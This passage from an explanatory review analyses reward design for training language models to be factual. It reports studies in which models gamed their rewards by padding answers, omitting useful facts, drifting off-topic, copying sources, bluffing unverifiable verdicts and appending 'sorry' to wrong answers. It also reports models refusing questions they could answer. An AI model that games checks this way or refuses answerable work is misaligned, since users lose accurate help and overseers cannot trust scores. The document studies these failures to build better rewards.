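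With FORK, the win rate on the same medical questions was 68.0%. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, it was 74.1%, compared with 22.1% for the coverage reward. Coverage stayed about the same and answers were up to 2.6 times shorter. But the method depends heavily on the rubric, because a true and useful sentence that matches no rubric point counts as unnecessary. An incomplete rubric would again teach the model to leave out useful information. The graders that Ryu and colleagues considered for training also agreed only moderately with stronger models on which sentences were necessary, though they agreed better on factual correctness.

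A model can also game an F1 score, which combines precision and coverage. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to critique other models' answers and rewarded when its critiques resembled human ones. When the reward measured only how much of the human critique the model covered, it wrote far too many points. An F1 score worked at first, but later in training the model began to repeat identical points, and its reward rose while its final judgments got worse. Having the judge check for repetition first fixed the problem. Repetition doesn't raise the Object Consistency Score, because it counts each object once, however often the caption names it.

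### Do all-or-nothing rewards resist gaming?

Chen, Asai and colleagues recommend an all-or-nothing reward, the kind that shortened answers in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They argue that a graded score rewards small changes that don't improve an answer. An all-or-nothing reward gives no partial credit for such changes. In their runs, the model trained on VeriScore drifted towards true but irrelevant statements and safe generalities. A 0-to-10 factuality rating from the same verifier also failed, because the model learned which styles the verifier rated highly.

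Their evidence on omission also looks good at first. In biographies by Qwen3-8B, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were false. Its answers on AlpacaEval also got shorter, and their quality held up.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this when training includes a KL penalty. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy for a reward $r$ is

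$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Under an all-or-nothing reward, the exponential factor is the same for every answer that passes. Passing answers therefore keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model, and the reward doesn't favor the blandest or shortest of them. Suppose the starting model writes twenty claims 95% of the time and one claim 5% of the time, and each claim is 90% reliable. In the best policy, one-claim answers rise to about 28%, so most answers still make twenty claims. With a graded reward and $\beta=0.001$, a difference of 0.01 in reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a slight advantage for short or padded answers can make them dominate. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and GRPO's rescaling changes the numbers, but the contrast between the two rewards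 remains.

The protection therefore depends on the KL penalty. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with $\beta$ at 0.001 the model gamed their reward by giving overly short, uninformative answers, and that 0.003 prevented this. In their main runs they used 0.003 for Qwen3-4B and 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, so the right value seems to vary by model. They also stopped training if any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%, which would end a run before its answers became useless. Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty.

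The two groups' rewards also differ in how they treat details that the documents don't mention. Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward doesn't penalize them, but Wang and colleagues' reward fails the whole answer if it contains even one, which makes each extra claim much riskier.

The choice of test matters just as much. Only 29% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies were correct to begin with, so a model can cut its doubtful claims from such a text and lose few correct ones. In Wang and colleagues' biographies, too, the number of correct claims rose for one model and fell only slightly for the other. The heavy losses appeared on supplied documents and LongFact, where most claims were true from the start. Chen, Asai and colleagues don't report the number of correct claims on a test of that kind, but their stable AlpacaEval results suggest their model's answers didn't become much less useful.

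Evidence is mixed on whether a graded score would shrink answers less than an all-or-nothing score. In the BALTO experiments, which required support for every claim, rewarding the share of supported claims preserved more content than the all-or-nothing score on all three datasets. When Wang and colleagues switched from an all-or-nothing score to a graded one, claims became only marginally more accurate, but they don't report how the number of claims changed.

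All-or-nothing rewards discourage padding but don't prevent omission by themselves. Chen, Asai and colleagues probably got good results in large part because they also used a KL penalty, a lenient verifier and early stopping. Anyone who copies their reward should copy those as well, and should track the number of correct claims per answer on questions the starting model already answers mostly correctly, because omission does the most damage there.

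## When the model refuses or hedges: what "I don't know" should earn

Refusing to answer is the extreme case of saying less, and it is the safest response to every question if the reward only penalizes errors. But if a refusal earns no more than an error, the model loses nothing by guessing and should always guess. The reward for refusing therefore determines how sure the model has to be before it answers.

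### The confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer earns $R_+$, a wrong one $R_-$ and an abstention $R_0$. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $pR_+ + (1-p)R_-$ on average. This is more than $R_0$ when

$$p>\frac{R_0-R_-}{R_+-R_-}$$

A model that maximizes its expected reward answers only above this threshold. The table applies the rule to five reward schemes, and to a question that the model has a 60% chance of getting right:

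| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold | Average reward for answering at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | answer |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.8 | abstain |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | abstain |

If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should guess between nine equally plausible names, but not between eleven. If "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer earns −3 instead, one error cancels three right answers, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above three in four.

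Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged. A penalty for errors and a bonus for abstaining are therefore interchangeable in principle. For example, rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error give the same threshold as 1, 0.5 and 0.

In a long answer, leaving out a claim is a form of abstaining. If each claim earns its own reward, the rule applies to each one separately, as it did in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Giving one reward for the whole answer is much harsher. An answer with twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 36% chance of being flawless. If a flawless answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an answer with any error earns −1, the model does better on average by abstaining.

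### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations persist largely because most benchmarks use the scheme in the first row. When abstaining earns the same as an error, it is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so its expected score is still higher than the zero for abstaining.

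"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' guesses about facts such as birthdays to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but this would lower its benchmark scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though perhaps less than for a fair answer containing hallucinations.

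"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. The penalty is 1 for $t=0.5$ and 9 for $t=0.9$. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for $t=0.75$, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) Because the question states the threshold, a single model can do well at every setting by being more cautious when the penalty is higher.

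OpenAI's PersonQA figures for o1 and o3 show how much the ranking of two models can depend on the penalty. Assuming again that both rates count all the questions, the results are:

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 37% | 16% | 47 | 31 | −1 |
| o3 | 59% | 8% | 33% | 59 | 26 | −40 |

The newer model scores higher only if the penalty is below about 0.7, which corresponds to a threshold of 41%. At a penalty of 3, a model that declined every question would outscore both. Neither model was told about any penalty, so the last two columns don't show how well either could have scored if it had been.

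*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports a more extreme case. After training with the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest accuracy of six versions on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, at 5.2% against 3.4% for the untrained model. But it declined only 41% of the questions, down from 81%, so its wrong answers rose from about 15% to 53%. The fine-tuning before reinforcement learning probably caused most of this shift, since accuracy hardly changed during reinforcement learning.

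One objection is that benchmarks are not training rewards. A developer can train with a penalty for errors and accept a lower ranking, so the argument is about developers' incentives. Those incentives have changed somewhat, as the net score on Artificial Analysis' factual benchmark now subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

The incentive to guess also affects the training updates less directly than the argument implies. If a model never gets a question right, its errors and refusals all earn 0, so GRPO learns nothing from them, a problem that Li and Ng describe. The pressure to guess comes only from questions that the model sometimes gets right, but the experiments below show that it spreads to questions the model never gets right.

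Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another limit. Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is, and it leaves out hedges, omitted details and requests for clarification.

### What happens when abstaining has its own reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards directly. One gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave +1, 0 and −1 for right answers, abstentions and errors. They trained with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, with the abstentions worked out by subtraction:

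| Setting and reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, untrained | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% |
| With retrieved documents, untrained | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |

With the two-way reward, the model stopped abstaining entirely, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. It answered even a group of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, and got nearly all of them wrong. With the three-way reward, it declined to answer 84.5% of those questions.

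Without documents, the three-way reward slightly lowered the share of right answers, so the whole improvement came from abstaining. With documents, the share rose, but by less than half as much as with the two-way reward. Qwen2.5-7B gave slightly fewer right answers in both settings.

GRPO puts the threshold of 0.5 into practice in a simple way. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's average reward is negative, which happens when wrong answers outnumber right ones. Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention with −0.5 or +0.5. The rule gives thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 for these runs, and the results on CRAG with documents follow it closely:

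| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

From the first run to the second, abstentions rose by 8.6 points and correct answers fell by 1.1, so about 13% of the answers the model withheld would have been correct. From the second run to the third, that share was about 63%. As the threshold rises, the model withholds more correct answers for each error it avoids.

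Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. But they measure truthfulness as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which scores answers the same way as the reward they prefer. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the run that rewarded abstaining with +0.5 would come first, with 51.6 points against 49.2.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. It adds a point for correct formatting and up to one more for the share of facts in the reasoning that are supported. On 300 SimpleQA questions, training cut the error rate of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 78.0% to 57.7%. Refusals rose by about the same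 amount, from 20.3% to 40.7%, and the model got about five questions right both before and after training.

This is still an improvement for the user, who sees fewer false answers and loses nothing. But the model didn't become much better at telling what it knew from what it didn't. It went on answering 59% of the questions, and fewer than 3% of those answers were right. A model that followed the threshold would have refused nearly all of those questions.

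The credit for refusing seems to matter more than the check on the reasoning. Without that check, refusals still rose to 37.3%. When the reward penalized refusals as much as errors, refusals first rose, then fell back to 20.3% as the model returned to guessing.

KnowRL's published reward can also lead to very different refusal rates. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports reruns in which every run with the released learning rate collapsed into refusals, as did every run without the initial fine-tuning stage. With that stage and 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the model refused only 0.2% of the time near the end of training. The released model declines most SimpleQA questions, and its score rises from 2.0 to 5.7 because the metric excludes refusals.

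### When a refusal counts as a correct answer

Wang and colleagues used rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 for short questions in their 2025 experiments, with −0.2 for responses in the wrong format. The threshold of 0.1 sounds lenient, but it had a large effect on questions that the models could seldom answer. These are the results with the summary of the reasoning, again with the abstentions worked out by subtraction:

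| Model and test | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 34% → 45% | 0% → 26% | 66% → 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 3% → 2% | 27% → 85% | 71% → 13% |
| MiMo-7B, TriviaQA | 37% → 46% | 2% → 26% | 62% → 28% |
| MiMo-7B, SimpleQA | 2% → 2% | 47% → 84% | 51% → 14% |

Before training, fewer than 4% of the answers that Qwen3-4B attempted on SimpleQA were right, well below the threshold. Afterwards about 12% were.

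The models learned to refuse before they learned to answer correctly. On TriviaQA, MiMo-7B's hallucination rate fell steeply in the first 40 steps, while its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy began to climb only after the hallucination rate had levelled off. This order makes sense because the model can use the same phrase for every question it can't answer, but needs a different fact for each right answer.

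Standard GRPO also amplifies a small bonus for abstaining. Suppose one response in a group of eight abstains and earns 0.1, while the other seven are wrong. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the abstention has an advantage of about 2.6, the same as a right answer worth 1 would have in its place. Early in training, many groups contain no right answers, and in those groups GRPO reinforces abstaining as strongly as it would a right answer.

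The habit carried over to long answers. Checking by hand, Wang and colleagues found that after training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of FActScore's biography requests and MiMo-7B about 20%. Their all-or-nothing reward for long answers may have encouraged this, because the judging prompt exempts opinions, questions and disclaimers from needing support. If the judge follows that prompt literally, a polite refusal earns 0.8 after the deduction for thin content, while a rich biography earns 1 if it is flawless and 0 if it contains an error. Attempting a rich biography then scores better on average only if the chance of a flawless one is above 80%, and the model wrote a flawless biography only 5% of the time before training. The judge is also told to check whether the response completed the request, so the actual scoring may have been stricter.

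Refusals also affected the evaluation, which counts a response without claims as fully correct. Qwen3-4B scored 44% for fully correct biographies, but up to 30 of those percentage points could be refusals. In that case, only about a fifth of the biographies it did write were flawless. That share may be higher, because some refusals probably contained claims that failed the check. Some of MiMo-7B's refusals must have done so if its 20% refusal rate applies to the version with the summary, since only 10% of its responses counted as fully correct.

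The habit also depended on an instruction in the prompt. In a separate run, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When Wang and colleagues left this instruction out of all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, possibly because the model hardly ever tried refusing without the instruction, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces. Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before every conversation. An evaluation that includes the instruction is little guide to how the model behaves in a product that doesn't.

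### Warranted abstention and evasion

An abstention is warranted when the model would probably have been wrong or the question has no answer, and evasive when the model would probably have been right. Because a refusal rate counts both kinds, evaluators can tell them apart by asking the starting model each question several times and checking whether the trained model now declines questions that the starting model got right.

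Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran this test on grade-school mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and different penalties for errors. At the start, 70% of the model's answers were right and it abstained on 2% of held-out problems. After 100 steps:

| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Problems on which it abstained |
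|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | at least 99% (two runs) |

With a penalty of 2.9, most abstentions appear warranted. The model declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and 1% of the rest. With a penalty of 9.4, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts, which a model that maximized its reward would have answered.

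The formula for the threshold describes the best policy, but training doesn't always find it. Early on, abstaining earned a higher average reward than answering, and the updates made abstaining more likely on all problems. Answers disappeared from the training samples within 80 steps, before the model had become accurate enough or learned to tell easy problems from hard ones. Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 9 for a threshold of 0.9 may be reasonable for grading a finished model, but it looks dangerous as a fixed training reward for a model that is right 70% of the time.

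Fine-tuning on examples can cause the same failure. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to say "I don't know" to every CRAG question on which all 256 of its sampled answers had been wrong. It then declined to answer 91% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, although it had solved 83% of the full set before fine-tuning. Llama trained with the three-way reward declined only 3% and solved 85%.

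### Vague and hedged statements

A model can also avoid errors by giving vague answers. Suppose someone asks when Clara Voss, the designer of the fictional Velmar Bridge, was born. The model is 60% sure of the exact date, 85% sure of the year and 99% sure of the century. If the reward is the share of supported claims, "in the nineteenth century" earns the highest expected reward, even though it is the least useful of the three answers.

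The remedy is to reward correct statements more when they are more specific. Suppose a correct date earns 1, a correct year 0.6 and a correct century 0.1, and any error loses 1. If the model has a 60% chance of being right about the date, 85% about the year and 99% about the century, the expected rewards are 0.20, 0.36 and 0.09, so it should give the year. Kalai and colleagues similarly ask a model to give the most useful response of which it is at least $t$ confident. Rating how informative each claim is, as Wen and colleagues do in RLFH, is one way to build this into a reward.

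Responses with nothing to check are a harder problem. "Her early life shaped her later work in many ways" may contain no verifiable claims, so its score depends on how the metric handles such responses. That choice can affect the score more than training does. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that one model, FAITH, has 10% precision on general questions if responses without claims score 0, and 78% if they are excluded. The reward function should count this kind of evasive response as an abstention and score it no higher than "I don't know". Otherwise, training may encourage the model to replace honest refusals with empty sentences.

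Hedges such as "probably" cause problems whether the claim extractor drops or keeps them. If it drops the hedge, "She was probably born in 1889" is penalized as heavily as the flat statement when the year is wrong, so the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. If it keeps the hedge, the claim is almost impossible to refute, so the model does best by hedging everything.

Scoring the stated confidence avoids this. RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, adds a Brier score to the reward for a right answer, as Bottman and Oblomkov describe it. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. With $c=1$ for a right answer, $c=0$ for a wrong one, and $q$ for the stated confidence, such a reward is

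$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. At a 60% chance, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20. The first term is needed because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

This reward has no threshold for abstaining. An answer with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.01 on average, which is more than nothing, so the model should give it and label it as doubtful. The application can then decide which answers to show. This works well for a single question, but a biography with a percentage after every fact would be tedious. Wang and colleagues suggest a firm tone for confident answers, a tentative tone for less certain ones and a refusal for the rest, but they haven't tested this.

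### Rewards that teach bluffing

"I don't know" is a safe response that is also honest. In Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments, the safe response is instead a claim that the verifier can't check. They asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. No test can fully confirm the answer "correct", so they always reward it, even when the function is buggy.

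Let the unchecked answer earn $b$ and a confirmed bug earn $r$, and let $p$ be the chance that the model's failing input works. On a buggy program, looking for the bug pays better than bluffing when $pr>b$. This is the abstention rule again, with the bluff in place of "I don't know". The table shows how two small models did on held-out programs at the end of training:

| $pr/b$ | Qwen coder: bugs reported | Qwen coder: correct programs accepted | Phi-3.5: bugs reported | Phi-3.5: correct programs accepted |
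|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

Just below the threshold, both models ended up calling almost every program correct. At a ratio of 1.25, both at first dropped to reporting between 0% and 7% of bugs, and they were still recovering when training ended. This happened because updates on the correct programs in the training data made the models more likely to answer "correct" for every program. The effect faded once the models had learned to accept correct programs reliably. At a ratio of 3, the models instead reported bugs in about half of the programs that had none.

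A run that starts slightly below the threshold can recover if a real check decides the reward, because the model gets better at finding valid proof as it trains. On logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a checker recovered, ending with 68% to 85% honest answers. Four control runs rewarded the honest answer at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all four collapsed. In the collapsed models, a probe fitted before training could still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle using the activations, so the models had kept the information but stopped reporting it.

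Bottman and Oblomkov recommend giving a large reward for checked answers at first, then reducing it once the model succeeds often enough to stay above the threshold. On the harder puzzles, models trained at a ratio of 0.92 from the start ended at 20% to 47% honest. Models first trained with rewards only for valid proofs ended at 78% to 82% with the same final rewards. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty for errors and raise it as accuracy improves, though Bottman and Oblomkov did not test that schedule.

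All of these models had fewer than four billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved long factual answers. Still, the comparison of $pr$ with $b$ is easy to apply to a factuality reward. Under Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward, a statement that no saved page addresses earns as much as one that the pages confirm. That makes $r$ equal to $b$, so the ratio of $pr$ to $b$ is $p$. Since $p$ is below 1 for any checkable claim that might be wrong, the reward favours claims that nobody can check. Their results show no collapse into such claims, perhaps because of the KL penalty and early stopping. For a margin of safety, a builder can reward claims less when the evidence doesn't settle them. If 80% of the model's checkable claims are true and each true one earns 1, an unsettled claim should earn less than 0.8.

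## When the model pads, drifts or writes broken text

A model can also raise its truth score with statements that are true and easy to confirm but useless to the reader. It can answer an easier question than the one it was asked. If the scorer looks only for certain objects or words, the model can score well without writing proper sentences. A more accurate verifier doesn't prevent any of this, because the verdicts may already all be correct.

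### Diluting the error rate

Suppose a medical answer makes ten claims and two are false, an error rate of 20%. If the model adds thirty true but trivial claims, such as that the heart pumps blood, the answer has 2 errors in 40 claims, or 5%. A penalty equal to the error rate falls by three quarters, but the reader still gets both errors, in a text with four times as many claims. *Baichuan-M3* lists this dilution as one of two main ways to game such a penalty, along with saying less.

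Its remedy starts by turning each claim into a vector and grouping claims with very similar vectors, so that each group counts once. Each remaining claim $k$ then gets a weight $w_k$, which is its highest cosine similarity to any sentence in the response. With $e_k=1$ for a claim that the verifier refutes or can't settle, and 0 for any other, the reward is

$$R_{\text{fact}}=-\frac{\sum_k w_k e_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

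The table applies this to the medical answer. It assumes a weight of 0.7 for the original claims and 0.95 for the added ones:

| Answer | Plain error rate | With grouping | With grouping and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, two false | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, with three trivial facts restated thirty times | 5% | 15% | 14% |
| The same, with thirty different trivial facts | 5% | 5% | 4% |

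Grouping works well against repetition but not against padding with thirty different facts. The weights may even increase the reward for such padding. They measure how closely a claim resembles the response's own wording, although *Baichuan-M3* presents them as a measure of importance, meant to penalize an error in the diagnosis more than one in an aside. A trivial fact in its own short sentence produces a claim almost identical to that sentence, so its weight is near 1. An important finding that shares a long sentence with four others resembles that sentence less and gets a lower weight. Comparing each claim with the question would come closer to measuring importance.

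Grouping can also hide errors, because claims that differ only in a drug's dose have nearly the same vector. If the claim with the correct dose represents the group, the one with the wrong dose is not penalized. *Baichuan-M3* acknowledges this problem with similar vectors in its system for reusing old verdicts.

The total reward is $R_{\text{task}}+\lambda R_{\text{fact}}$, where $R_{\text{task}}$ is a checklist score between 0 and 1. The factor $\lambda$ is close to 0 when the task score is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95, so the model can learn the task before the penalty makes it cautious. As a side effect, for any response with a weighted error rate above 8%, there is a range of task scores in which doing the task better lowers the total reward. For example, if a fifth of a response's weighted claims are wrong, a task score of 0.80 gives a total of 0.785, but a task score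 of 0.95 gives 0.751.

Training with this reward cut the share of refuted claims from 4.7% to 2.5% and the share of unsettled ones from 3.6% to 2.1%. The score on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1, so the answers apparently stayed about as useful. But both error rates divide by the total number of claims, so padding answers with true claims would also lower them, and the number of false claims per answer would be better evidence.

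The model's predecessor had also learned to pad its answers with wordy passages and defensive boilerplate that satisfied fixed checklists. For the new version, the developers kept adding rules. A program searches for high-scoring answers with hidden faults and drafts a rule against each fault, which human experts then review. A rule takes effect only if many responses break it, and it expires once responses stop breaking it. This targets the padding the model actually produces, but a habit could return after its rule expires.

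### Drifting to an easier subject

The easiest true statements for a model to add are often about a related subject. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and highly accurate but included almost nothing about Wildes.

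To prevent such answers, they designed a reward with three parts:

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the response is malformed}\\[1ex] \dfrac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+F)+\mu W & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$F$ is again the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. The first term rewards precision, and the second rewards detail, with a logarithm so that each further claim adds less. The third rewards answer relevance and general quality. The judge for this term is Llama-3.1-8B as it was before this training. It writes its own answer to the question and compares it with the trained model's answer. $W$ is 1 if the judge prefers the trained model's answer and 0 if it doesn't.

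They then trained with different weights. The results are averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged the win rate, which is the share of comparisons won against the untrained model:

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
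| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When precision was the only reward, the trained model made more supported claims than the untrained model and less than half as many unsupported ones, yet GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers. Reinforcement learning had started from a fine-tuned version with 17.5 supported claims per answer and a win rate of 51.0%, so it added more than twelve supported claims per answer but made the answers worse overall.

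Adding the detail term raised precision by almost five points, which surprised Chen and colleagues. The number of unsupported claims didn't fall, but the model added eight supported claims per answer, so the errors became a smaller share of the total. *Baichuan-M3* warns about this dilution, and Chen and colleagues measured it. When they looked at the answers, they found that many of the additions were general statements with little bearing on the question.

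Compared with rewarding precision alone, adding the relevance term raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. The paper proposes a three-part reward, but its main model uses only precision and relevance, with $\lambda=0$, and has a win rate of 54.4%. Adding the detail term gave a win rate of 51.8% or 45.7%, depending on the term's weight.

The main model may still drift. Its win rate is 65% on LongFact and 60% on biographies, but 47% on Factory-Hard, a set of questions about which the untrained model knew little. On that set, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. An answer with more than twice as many supported claims should normally win more comparisons, so some of those claims were probably irrelevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* also found irrelevant filler from every method that gives long answers.

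DPO also causes drift. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and made a preference pair from the two that differed most in precision, provided their lengths differed by no more than about 10%. They matched the lengths to stop the model from learning to write less, and supported claims rose from 17.5 in the fine-tuned version to 25.7. But the win rate fell to 37.8%, even lower than with GRPO and precision alone.

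### How much should relevance be worth?

A weight of 0.1 for relevance isn't always enough. Compare a short, relevant answer in which 8 of 10 claims are supported with a padded one in which 38 of 40 are. Suppose the judge prefers the short answer to its own but not the padded one. With $\mu=0.1$, the rewards are:

| $\lambda$ | Short answer | Padded answer | $\mu$ needed to favour the short answer |
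|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.93 | above 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 | above 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.29 | above 0.35 |

The padded answer gets a higher reward in every row. With $\lambda=0$, its precision is higher by $38/41-8/11$, or about 0.20, which is twice the value of winning the comparison.

The real training runs went better than this example suggests, perhaps because answers sampled from the same model seldom differ by thirty claims. With $\lambda=0$, adding six true claims to the short answer raises its precision term by 0.096, slightly less than the reward it loses by losing the comparison. Adding seven raises the term by 0.106, which is slightly more than that loss. But this assumes that padding always loses the comparison. If padding only cuts the chance of winning from 60% to 30%, the average loss is 0.03, and two extra claims more than make up for it.

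A builder can raise $\mu$ or make relevance a condition, so that an answer gets no reward for its facts unless it addresses the question. With a condition, extra facts can't make up for irrelevance, but the judge's mistakes do more harm, because a good answer wrongly marked irrelevant loses all its reward for facts. It also helps to judge relevance directly instead of by comparison with the original model's answer. That answer is easy to beat, and one that beats it by a wide margin can include some padding without losing reward.

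### Copying the source

When a question comes with a document, an entailment reward gives credit for every sentence that the document implies. A copied sentence always meets that test, so copying is the safest way to score. If someone asks when the Velmar Bridge opened, a model could paste in the whole encyclopedia entry and get full marks, leaving the reader to find the year.

When Wu, Hu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, their question-answering model copied more. That reward had limited copying even though no rule prohibited it.

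A builder can measure copying as the share of the answer made up of long runs of words that also appear in the document. The minimum run should be fairly long, perhaps ten words, because a good answer has to repeat names, figures and technical terms exactly. For summaries, a length limit prevents the model from copying the whole source, though it can still copy the opening paragraphs. Adding a reward for coverage discourages this if the important points are spread through the document.

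### Lists, repetition and bad grammar

Padded and copied text is at least readable, but a model can write ungrammatical text when the scorer ignores how words fit together, as CLIP similarity largely does. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, not to judge grammar, so a string of relevant words can score as well as a proper description. In 2022, Cho and colleagues found that captioning models trained on CLIP similarity began to repeat words and make grammatical errors. To fix this, they added a grammar score, trained using captions with repeated, missing or shuffled words as negative examples.

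*Re$^3$Cap* (2026) still describes such rewards as highly susceptible to gaming, because the scoring models are poor at assessing how the parts of a scene relate to each other. *CCCaption* (2026) attributes excessive length and severe hallucination to the use of reinforcement learning in captioning more generally.

Object-counting scores have the same weakness. For the ski photo, the list "person, skis, backpack, dog" gets a perfect Object Consistency Score. Nguyen and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to prevent such lists. The captions they published from the trained model are complete sentences and read better than the original model's. One of the original model's captions describes clock radios as "giving evidence of activity happening here throughout time frames".

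A reward for a single word is also easy to game. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, when they trained models to forget the names of certain people. The reward deducted 0.6 for each mention of a forgotten name and added 0.5 for the word "sorry", which was supposed to indicate an honest refusal. But a response that gave the wrong name followed by "sorry" also earned the 0.5. One model, Qwen3-VL-4B, exploited this because it tended to name the wrong person when it didn't recognize a face.

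Jia and colleagues solved this before reinforcement learning began by including polite refusals in the fine-tuning examples, which gave the model an honest way to earn the 0.5. They did not change the reward's wording, so this works only as long as the model keeps giving the honest response. A reward that checked whether the response names anyone would close the loophole directly.

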